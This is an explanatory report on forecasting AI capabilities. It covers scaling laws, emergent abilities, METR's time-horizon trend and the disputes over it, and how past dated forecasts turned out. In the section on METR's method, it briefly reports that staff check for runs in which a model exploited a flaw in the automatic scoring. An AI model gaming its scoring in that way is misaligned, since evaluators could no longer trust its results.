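A forecast of the loss could be very accurate and still miss a large change in what a model can do, because the loss is an average over every token in the text and most abilities affect very few of them. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a difficult sum, and a new model gives those answers a probability near 1 where its predecessor gave them 1%. The new model gets almost all of these sums right instead of almost none, but the average loss falls by only 4.6 divided by 10,000, or about 0.0005.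 For a loss of around 2, this is 0.02%, a tenth of the error in the Delphi forecast.

Performance on individual tasks can improve steadily with scale, level off or get worse, as *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed existing data on the relation between pretraining loss and task performance. They found a close fit to a linear law, after a suitable transformation of the scores, in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the experimental setting could change the trend entirely, so a forecaster can't safely assume that a relation found in one setting will hold in another.

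### Abilities that appear suddenly

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They argue that nobody can predict such abilities by extrapolating the performance of smaller models. For example, on a set of arithmetic problems that included three-digit addition, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached about 13 billion parameters, and then scores rose sharply.

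Newer models show the same pattern. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) tested the Delphi models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Every model trained with less than 10^22 operations solved between 0.5% and 2% of them, while the model trained with 10^23 solved 25.9%.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied to Wei and colleagues in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). They argued that the jumps come from how researchers score answers. Many tests give full marks for an exactly correct answer and none for a nearly correct one. When the three researchers scored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many digits it got wrong, the sudden jump became a gradual improvement.

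If a model must get all 10 steps of a problem right, and has the same independent chance of success at each, then its chance of solving the problem is its accuracy per step raised to the tenth power.

| Accuracy per step | Chance of solving the whole problem |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

As accuracy per step rises from 50% to 70%, the score on a test of 100 such problems stays close to zero. Between 80% and 95%, it rises from 11% to 60%. A researcher who looked only at the final answers would think the model had suddenly learned to do the task.

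The Delphi models provide some evidence for this explanation. According to Marin's model card, models trained with less than about 10^21 operations score near chance on benchmarks, but the probabilities they assign to correct answers rise smoothly as training compute increases.

The jump still matters, because someone who needs a working program can't use one with a fatal mistake. The all-or-nothing score is therefore often the right measure of usefulness. And a forecaster who knows that the underlying improvement is smooth still needs to predict it very precisely. With 10 steps, an accuracy of 93% per step gives a 48% chance of success, and 97% gives 74%. For a real task, the forecaster may not know how many steps there are or whether a mistake at one step makes a mistake at the next more likely.

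*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces another difficulty in predicting multiple-choice scores to the probabilities that models assign to the wrong options. Suppose a smaller model assigns 10% to the correct option and 5% to the strongest wrong one, and a larger model assigns 20% to the correct option. The larger model still answers correctly if the strongest wrong option rises to 8%, but it answers incorrectly if that option rises to 25%, even though the probability of the correct option has doubled. To predict the score, a forecaster therefore also has to predict how the probability of each wrong option changes.

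The scoring argument explains how steady progress can look sudden, but it is no reason to think that progress on every skill is steady. It also doesn't explain why performance on some tasks first falls and then rises, as it did on Hindsight Neglect.

### Forecasting benchmark scores from small models

Since 2025, researchers have had more success predicting benchmark scores directly. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski et al., 2026) reports that the logarithm of accuracy follows a power law in training compute if the ratio of tokens to parameters stays fixed. For example, suppose a model answers 10% of questions correctly and every tenfold increase in compute halves the size of that logarithm. Models trained with 10, 100 and 1,000 times as much compute would then score 32%, 56% and 75%, with the curve flattening as it approaches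 100%. Krajewski and colleagues tested such predictions on models with up to 17 billion parameters, using up to 6.7 times the training compute of the experiments they had fitted.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* replaces a fixed formula with a neural network trained on the records of many open models. The network uses a model's accuracy so far and its losses on individual tokens to predict its later accuracy. On 66 tasks, its mean error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped logistic curves. It also worked on families of models that were absent from its training data.

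Both methods depend on a trend in the available scores, and small models' scores often have none. When there is no trend, Marin's team first predicts the probabilities that a larger Delphi model will give to correct answers, then converts those into accuracy with a curve fitted to other developers' models. This works only if the relationship between probability and accuracy is the same for Delphi models as for the others.

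Van Adrichem and colleagues found another way to get information from models that score almost zero, which is to give them part of the solution. In one version, they showed each model the worked solution with some of the words hidden. With half the words hidden, every Delphi model trained with at least 9 × 10^18 operations solved more than 7% of the GSM8K problems. Without help, nearly all of these models would have scored almost zero.

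More help had much the same effect as more training compute, at a fairly constant exchange rate. The researchers could therefore fit one formula to all the combinations of help and compute:

accuracy = max(*F*, *L* + (*A* − *L*) × σ(β₁*C* + β₂*H* + β₃))

In this formula, *C* is the logarithm of the training compute, *H* is the amount of help, and σ is the S-shaped function used in the Epoch Capabilities Index. *F* is the near-zero score of models too weak for the task, *A* is the highest score the curve can reach, and *L* is the level from which the curve starts. After fitting the formula to small models, the researchers set *H* to zero and predicted the score of a large model working alone.

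Their best result used a stronger version of help, in which a second model that had seen the solution influenced each word of the answer. Using models trained with at most 10^20 operations, they predicted the score of a target model trained with a thousand times as much compute to within 3 percentage points of the actual 25.9%. An ordinary scaling law fitted to the same models was 13 points too low, and still 12 points too low when they added models with up to a tenth of the target's compute. Across the model families and benchmarks in the main comparison, help from partial solutions or a second model reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

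The improvement was largest where the ordinary method had very little data. Fitted to only two of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, the ordinary method predicted that the 32-billion-parameter version would solve nearly all the problems on AIME, a difficult maths competition. The model solved 12%. The forecast with hints was off by 3 percentage points.

However, these tests used existing models, and the researchers chose their formula after seeing how whole model families behaved. OpenAI and Marin registered their forecasts before training ended, which is a harder test. The thousandfold forecast also required several copies of most models, each trained from a different random starting point. With one copy at each size, the mean error of the researchers' forecasts for the largest Delphi model rose from 3.3 points to 10.2. The method also needs benchmarks with known, readable solutions, so it can't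 forecast when an AI will solve a problem that no person has solved.

For very weak models, it can even be unclear which measure of ability a forecaster should predict. Van Adrichem and colleagues took seven models that scored between 1.7% and 3.0% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. They ranked the models by average accuracy, then by how many questions each could solve in at least one of 50 attempts. The two rankings had almost nothing in common. Both measures are reasonable, but a smooth trend in one may not help much in predicting the other.

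All these forecasts assume that the larger model is built much like the smaller ones. If a company changes its data or training method as it scales up, the old curve doesn't describe the model it will build. Some algorithmic improvements also help large models more than small ones, so a developer can't always measure their benefit in advance by testing them on small models.

### Reinforcement learning

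Companies now follow pretraining with large amounts of reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, a program or another model grades the attempts, and training makes successful ones more likely. By 2025, OpenAI had increased the compute for this stage more than tenfold between its reasoning models o1 and o3.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours of graphics-processor (GPU) time looking for a scaling law for this stage. Their formula is

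*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*_mid/*C*)^*B*)

where *R* is the share of problems the model solves, *R*₀ its share at the start, *C* the compute and *A* a ceiling. At *C*_mid the model has made half of its possible gain, and *B* determines how steeply it improves. If *B* is 2, about the value they found for their own training method, the model has made 80% of the gain at twice *C*_mid and 94% at four times *C*_mid. The next doubling brings very little.

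In their largest test, they trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours closely predicted the rest. For a larger model, they extended a curve from 16,000 hours to 45,000. Three repeated runs gave ceilings that varied by about two percentage points.

These predictions extend to only two to three times the fitted compute, whereas researchers have extrapolated hundreds or thousands of times for pretraining. The test problems also came from the same collection as the training problems. Khatri and colleagues saw improvement on a separate maths competition too, but didn't try to establish a law for how well the training transfers to new kinds of problem.

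The choice of curve matters even when extrapolating a short distance. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares an S-shaped curve with a straight line on a logarithmic compute axis. The two were often nearly indistinguishable over the first 200 training steps. When training continued to step 350, with almost twice the compute, the straight line increasingly overestimated the results because it has no ceiling. The predictions held up well for mathematics, which the models had trained on, but were less reliable for coding and planning.

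The ceiling depends on the training method. In one of Khatri and colleagues' experiments, computing a model's last layer with greater numerical precision raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. A forecaster who trusted the first curve would have concluded that no amount of compute could get the model to 55%. Some methods that looked better at first had lower ceilings, so a company that compared them only on short runs would have picked the wrong one.

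*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) tests predictions further out, at ten to a hundred times the compute of the runs used to fit the curve. It nevertheless argues against the existence of scaling laws for arbitrary reinforcement-learning environments (the tasks and rules under which a system learns). If this is right, a developer training on a new kind of work can't assume that the old curve applies, and may have to do much of the training before it knows whether a scaling law holds.

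## METR's time horizon: extrapolating the length of tasks

Scaling laws predict a loss or a benchmark score, and a forecaster can't easily tell from either how much useful work a model could do. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit, bases its forecasts on a more practical measure, the length of tasks a model can complete. It estimates each model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time, and tracks how this horizon grows from one release to the next. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, and its chart has become one of the best known in AI.

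### From timed tasks to a trend

The method needs tasks of very different lengths. Nathan Witkin, a critic of the method, breaks down the original 170 tasks in *Against the METR graph*: 66 take a person between one and 30 seconds, 97 take between about a minute and 30 hours, and seven are AI research problems that take at least eight hours. Timothy B. Lee (2026) gives examples in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The easiest tasks include questions about the syntax of a programming language. One eight-hour task is to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies by writing custom code for graphics processors. One of the hardest, at about 30 hours, is to make a four-wheeled robot follow a curved path quickly even though its wheels slip.

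METR pays software engineers, machine-learning engineers and cybersecurity specialists to attempt the tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these people have about five years of experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as two hours long. For some tasks, METR has no reliable timings and uses an expert's estimate or the time someone needed when checking the task for errors.

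The AI model then attempts each task six times. A program scores the results, and METR's staff look for runs in which the model exploited a flaw in the scoring. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the successes and failures, which can be written as

*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *P* is the chance of success on a task that takes people a time *t*, *h* is the time horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *P* is one half. A model with a horizon of two hours and a *b* of 1 would succeed on 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

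METR also reads an 80% horizon off the same curve. In this example, that horizon is half an hour. The 80% horizon may fall when a new model does better on the longest tasks and no better on short ones, because the fitted curve becomes flatter. METR (2026) acknowledges this problem and suggests a more flexible curve.

Finally, METR plots the horizon of each record-setting model against its release date. The vertical axis is logarithmic, so a straight line means the horizon doubles at regular intervals. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025, when the best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. They predicted that in under a decade AI would independently complete a large fraction of the software tasks that take people days or weeks.

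### What a two-hour horizon means

The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, though people often take it for the length of time an AI can work unattended. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people do.

A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds in about half of its attempts at two-hour tasks overall, rather than completing half of each task, and its success rate varies from task to task. METR gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, whose horizon was then about 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

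The steps of a long task also have to depend on each other. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could do them at once. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that only someone who remembers the previous repairs can understand.

### Revisions to the trend

The seven-month doubling time covers the whole period from 2019, and there were early signs that progress had sped up. Kwa and colleagues had already noticed that the doubling time in 2024 may have been four months. In August 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, 185 for 2024 and 210 historically. He had earlier seen reasonable arguments that horizons would reach eight hours by then,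 but they had not.

In January 2026 METR revised its tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes the new set of 228 tasks, 31 of which would take a person at least eight hours, up from 14. METR then re-estimated the doubling time, using different starting years for the models' release dates.

| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
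| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

(The revised figure in the first row still uses the old estimates for the three earliest models.)

The choice of starting year affects the doubling time most. On the original tasks, starting in 2024 instead of 2019 almost halves it, whereas changing the tasks shortens it by about a fifth at most. That is still a large change, given that the AI models are mostly the same. On the new tasks, one GPT-4 version's horizon fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6 minutes and GPT-5's rose from 2 hours 18 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so the revised trend partly measures something different from the original.

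Newer models soon became too capable for the revised tasks as well. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR needs tasks on both sides of the 50% point to locate it, but Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks available. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed an estimate of 14.5 hours to 8 or 20.

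Statistical details also began to matter. METR had made a mistake in regularisation, a technique that keeps fitted curves from becoming too extreme. Correcting the mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and older models' by less, as METR (2026) explains in a note on its modelling assumptions. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but timing people on them is expensive. At METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, one person's attempt at a 160-hour task costs $8,000, and few experienced programmers can take a month off work to try one.

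On 20 November 2026, METR published results on longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months and horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on the new tasks with checkable answers. On coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested. However, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most of the human times in the new set are estimates. METR has therefore extended the range of its measure partly by not timing real people on most of the new tasks, though such timing had distinguished the measure from other benchmarks.

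### How the March 2025 forecast came out

Twenty months passed between the first estimate and the November update. If a horizon of one hour had doubled every seven months, it would have reached

1 hour × 2^(20/7) ≈ 7 hours.

Reaching 27 hours takes 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months. The forecast was right that the time horizon would increase, but its slope was much too low.

Some of the gap may come from the change of tasks, since the January revision alone raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. But 27 hours is almost four times the forecast, so another change of that size would explain less than half of the gap. The calculated doubling time of 4.2 months also differs from METR's figure of 3.6 months, which would have turned one hour into 47 hours. METR fits its trend to many models, while the 4.2 months comes from two endpoints that METR measured on different tasks.

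The faster trend that METR had noticed in 2024 would have given a much better forecast. Doubling every four months turns one hour into 32 hours in 20 months. But in March 2025 that trend was based on only a few models, while the seven-month trend was based on six years of data, so the seven-month trend looked safer.

An error in the slope distorts a forecast more than an error in the level. If every horizon on the chart were ten times too long, AI would reach any given length 3.3 doublings later than the chart suggests. That is a fixed delay of 23 months at the old pace of one doubling every seven months, or 12 months at the new pace of one every 3.6. An error in the slope, however, grows the further ahead the forecast goes. Starting from one hour in March 2025, the horizon would reach 160 hours, about a month of work, in June 2029 at the old pace and in May 2027 at the new one.

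Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast in January 2026 that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40. The long-run trend gave slightly under 20 hours, but Cotra chose a higher figure because recent progress might be faster. Seven weeks later, after the result for Opus 4.6, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the forecast had been much too conservative. METR's November figure was 27 hours, close to the January forecast, though the two again rest on different sets of tasks. The Opus 4.6 result had made progress look faster than it turned out to be over the year, a possibility that its interval of 5 to 66 hours should have made clear.

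### Has progress sped up once, or does it keep speeding up?

A steeper slope could mean that progress has moved to a faster steady pace or that the pace is still rising, which would lead to quite different futures. When METR compared curves in March 2025, exponential growth fitted the time horizons much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a fixed date. The models released since then make the comparison harder to settle.

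In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI tested eight possible trend shapes on four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. The shapes included a single straight line, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and several curves that keep getting steeper. Epoch AI fitted each shape to the early data and used it to predict later results, then added one more observation and repeated the process. It compared the shapes mainly by their errors in predicting the next six months of results.

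On the first three measures, progress had sped up. The best predictions came from fitting separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models, with reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast. On the logarithmic scale used for METR's horizon, each line represents steady exponential growth, so this result favours a single speed-up over continuing acceleration. But several of the steepening curves also predicted well, and Epoch AI couldn't determine a precise growth rate.

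Progress on WeirdML V2 showed no sign of acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best. Models have only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. AI companies have not focused on this setting in recent reinforcement learning, which may be why reasoning models didn't speed up progress there. Epoch AI also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change with confidence. The three measures that accelerated focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works well because a program can check the answers.

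*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis of the January 2026 data, reports that four reasonable curves fit about equally well but lead to very different futures. Two forecasts that both start at 27 hours in November 2026 illustrate why. In the first, the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. In the second, the first doubling also takes 3.6 months, but each later one takes 10% less time than the one before.

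| Date | Constant doubling time | Doubling time shrinks by 10% each time |
|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| November 2027 | 270 hours | 390 hours |
| November 2028 | 2,700 hours | 37,000 hours |
| November 2029 | 28,000 hours | infinite |

After one year, the two forecasts differ by a factor of 1.4, far less than the uncertainty in METR's estimate for Opus 4.6, but after two years they differ by a factor of almost 14. Several timeline models rely on a shrinking doubling time of this kind.

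Measuring tasks in human time makes the shape of the trend even harder to interpret. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take people about two minutes and tasks that take them 30. Extending the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

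This could have exaggerated progress while the best models were crossing that range, roughly from GPT-4 in 2023 to the end of 2024. It can't explain the later rise from one hour to 27 hours, because Fithian found a nearly linear relation above 30 minutes. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more broadly that no measure of AI capability has equal steps, a familiar objection to chess ratings.

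### Disputes over the human times

The scale depends on how long people took to complete the tasks, and Witkin considers those timings too poor to support any meaningful conclusions from the chart. METR recruited mainly through its employees' professional networks. The original horizons relied on 286 successful human attempts at the 97 tasks in the largest group, about three per task. METR also paid by the hour, so people earned more by working slowly. It offered bonuses for speed, but Witkin argues that the chance of winning one was too small to offset this incentive for the average participant.

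Witkin's best evidence comes from METR's paper. METR gave people some real problems from its own code, and the engineers who maintained that code solved the same problems 5 to 18 times faster. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, participants spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. METR agrees that its timings probably overestimate how long an expert would need on familiar work. It advises readers to compare a two-hour task with two hours' work by a new employee or a freelancer who doesn't know the project.

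A common defence is that inflated times don't affect the trend. If every task really takes a fifth as long as METR estimates, every horizon falls to a fifth and the doubling time stays the same. Witkin replies that the inflation may be worse for long tasks. Suppose METR measures a horizon of one hour and, 16 months later, one of 16 hours. The horizon appears to have doubled four times, or once every four months. If an expert would really need four hours for the "16-hour" tasks and one hour for the one-hour tasks, it doubled only twice, or once every eight months.

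In November 2026, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested part of this dispute by accounting for the small number of attempts per task, the failed attempts and the tasks that no participant completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons changed more. Including failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, because a task that some people fail is harder than the successful times suggest. If the people METR chose all happened to be unusually fast or slow, by about as much as individuals typically differ, the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

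This is good evidence against Witkin's view that the small number of timings makes the trend meaningless. It doesn't show whether the timings are biased differently for long and short tasks. For example, METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler couldn't test. That would make long tasks look shorter than they are and lead METR to underestimate progress, the opposite of what Witkin suspects. Better data on who attempted which task could show which is right.

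Witkin also objects that the models may have seen some of the solutions in training, since about a third of the task families Witkin could identify had published solutions. A model that has memorised an answer gets credit for a task it might otherwise fail. METR's new tasks reduce this problem only if their solutions stay private.

### Unrealistic tasks and work that needs judgement

The original tasks differ from most jobs even where the timings are accurate. Kwa and colleagues note that a program scores every task, the AI works alone, resources are rarely scarce, a single mistake seldom causes failure, and the environment changes little unless the AI changes it. They also rated the tasks for "messiness", meaning how much they share the awkward features of real work. No model in the 2025 paper succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks this should have been the headline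 result.

A forecaster cares more about whether progress on messy work follows a similar trend from a lower starting point. Kwa and colleagues found similar but noisier trends on various subsets of their tasks. METR's later *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a rougher version of the method to other areas, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. It again found exponential growth, though the horizons differed widely between areas. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by factors of hundreds or thousands, so forecasters can't simply apply a forecast for software to another occupation.

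The November 2026 update includes results on tasks where success depends on judgement and feedback is poor. METR chose these tasks because they bear on the automation of AI research, the subject of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In one task, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers to use. The researchers judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

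Models are improving on such work, however. Faisal reports that METR rated the test designs of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar". METR has too few judgement tasks to estimate a doubling time. One reason to expect slower progress on these tasks is that companies find it harder to use reinforcement learning on work that no program can grade.

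Ramez Naam, an author and investor, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that the gap between tests and real work is already enormous. Naam used figures from OpenAI and Google on the tasks their own employees gave to AI. Faisal gives the resulting 80% horizons as an adjusted 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. Naam estimates that METR's method would give the same models horizons of roughly nine hours for OpenAI (33 times longer) and six hours for Google (41 times longer). Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied.

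Part of the gap comes from how Naam makes the comparison. Naam estimated the longer horizons by converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, rather than taking them from METR's measurements, so they carry the uncertainty of that conversion. An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to tasks that no one could complete. If 15% of the tasks employees hand over lack some necessary information, a model has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Employees are also likely to give a better model harder work, which would hold down its success rate even as it became more useful.

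These objections could explain much of a 33-fold gap, but probably not all of it. METR also found that models did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when it was scored automatically. A company that wants to know how much work it can delegate should therefore start from its own records, and use METR's trend at most to estimate how fast that amount might grow.

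### What an infinite horizon would mean

The second forecast in the table above reaches an infinite horizon in 2029. Ord points out that this would mean perfect reliability on tasks of this kind, not unlimited intelligence. In METR's curve, *t*/*h* approaches zero as the horizon *h* grows, so the chance of success approaches 100% for a task of any length *t*.

A simplified model shows how an AI's time horizon could become infinite through ordinary gains in reliability. In this model, the AI has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every hour of a task, counted in human time. If that chance is 2.5%, the AI completes a 27-hour task about half the time, so its horizon is about 27 hours. At 1% the horizon is 69 hours, and at 0.1% it is 693 hours, more than four months of full-time work. At zero it is infinite. An AI that learned to notice and repair all its mistakes on well-specified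 software tasks would have an infinite horizon on them, but it might still be unable to design a test that METR's researchers would want to use.

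## Dated forecasts of AI progress and how they came out

Forecasters can't use METR's trend to predict when AGI will arrive without knowing how long a time horizon AGI would need, so those who name a date have used other methods, such as polling experts, multiplying probabilities or writing out a scenario month by month. Some of their deadlines have passed, and other forecasts included earlier milestones that can already be checked.

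### Simon's twenty years

The American economist Herbert Simon made the best-known early forecast. In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), he predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a person can do, but he gave no probability. He and his colleague Allen Newell had written some of the first AI programs, which proved theorems in logic and solved puzzles, and he expected such methods to extend to the rest of human thought. By the 1985 deadline, no machine could hold an ordinary conversation or clean a room.

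Simon did little better with a narrower forecast. In 1958 he and Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, 39 years later. The early programs solved problems with a few clear rules, and Simon had no way to measure how much harder the remaining problems were.

Others at the time were more cautious. In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie polled the audience of a lecture series in London, and most thought human-level AI would take 50 years or longer, according to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019). That answer has held up better than Simon's forecast, but it was much harder to refute because it included "or longer".

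### Surveys of AI researchers

Later surveys asked for probabilities. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the third survey in a series, which questioned 2,778 researchers in October 2023. Some respondents estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others answered the same question about every occupation. Each person gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves.

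The table gives the year when the average curve reaches 50%. The occupation figure for 2016 comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which put full automation 122 years away.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. Yet the forecast date for occupations is about 70 years later than the date for tasks in the 2023 survey, and more than 100 years later in the 2022 survey. Grace and colleagues don't know why. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations followed questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made people think of obstacles.

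The forecasts also depended on how the question was asked. The half of respondents who named the years in which they would give a 10%, 50% and 90% chance put the 50% date for AI doing every task 17 years away, while the half who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. This gap is larger than the 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. That shift is still a real change of opinion, because both surveys mixed the two ways of asking and even 34 years was less than the 37 years in the 2022 result.

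ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between those two surveys, but the average date for 32 narrower tasks that appeared in both moved only one year earlier, and 11 of the dates moved later. The researchers can't have derived their date for general human-level AI from their dates for particular tasks, because the two would then have moved together.

Opinions have not always moved towards earlier dates either. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a separate survey from 2019, with a 50% date of 2060. It also reports that the date given by a panel of researchers surveyed in both 2016 and 2019 moved from 2062 to 2076.

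None of these dates for human-level AI has arrived, but one of the 2023 survey's narrower forecasts has already missed by more than 20 years. The researchers expected AI to need 27 years, until 2050, to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's Claude had proved one of these, the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Two organisations that work on the proof checker Lean endorsed the proof the next day, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Alpöge guided the search, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The survey may have meant an AI working alone, but few of the researchers can have expected AI to contribute this much within three years.

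The researchers' views on acceleration have been much steadier. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median respondent thought there was about an even chance that the argument for an intelligence explosion was broadly correct. The survey described such an explosion as AI doing nearly all research and technological progress becoming more than ten times faster in under five years.

More recent panels still give late dates for AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in spring 2026 the median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. The median date if that happened was 2050. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't happen, the panel's overall 50% date is closer to 2057. The same experts predicted that the longest 80% time horizon would rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the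 end of 2026. METR measured 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model before the survey closed.

### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which 169 people made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. Some were experts on AI or other subjects, and others were superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting contests. In July 2025, AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students. The superforecasters had given this a probability of 2.3% and the experts 8.6%, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

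Christiano and Yudkowsky, who had chosen the Olympiad as a test of their disagreement about takeoff, were also doubtful. Under the terms in Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), an AI built before the contest had to win gold within its time limits in at least one year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano put the probability at 8% after looking up past problems and the scores needed for medals. Yudkowsky, who had spent less time on the question, put it at 16% or higher.

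Christiano also worked out how much each result should change people's trust in the two forecasters. Yudkowsky, who won, had thought the gold medal unlikely too, but he had given it twice the probability that Christiano had. A strict scorekeeper who had trusted the two men equally would therefore now trust Yudkowsky twice as much. If AI had failed, Christiano would have gained a factor of only about 1.1 (0.92/0.84). Christiano later stopped recommending this adjustment, because neither man had thought about the question for long.

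Before the result, Christiano wrote that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. He said he would raise these probabilities less if the AI couldn't solve the hardest problem. He had separately put the chance of an AI solving that problem at 4%. The OpenAI and Google DeepMind systems each solved five problems and missed the sixth, which was the hardest under his rules.

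Christiano noted that he had almost no trend to extrapolate and that few people had invested in theorem proving. Much of the discussion under his post was about specialised programs. One former Olympiad medallist expected such a program to solve most geometry problems by algebra and to win gold in a year when the problems suited it. The systems that succeeded in 2025 were language models that reasoned in ordinary prose. The first reasoning models had come out only ten months earlier, so nobody could have fitted a trend to them in 2022.

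The tournament's participants also greatly underestimated how well language models would score on three AI benchmarks: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions) and QuALITY (reading comprehension). Across these three questions and the Olympiad one, the superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7% to the actual outcomes, and the experts 24.6%. The four questions aren't independent, since the same improvements in language models affected all of them.

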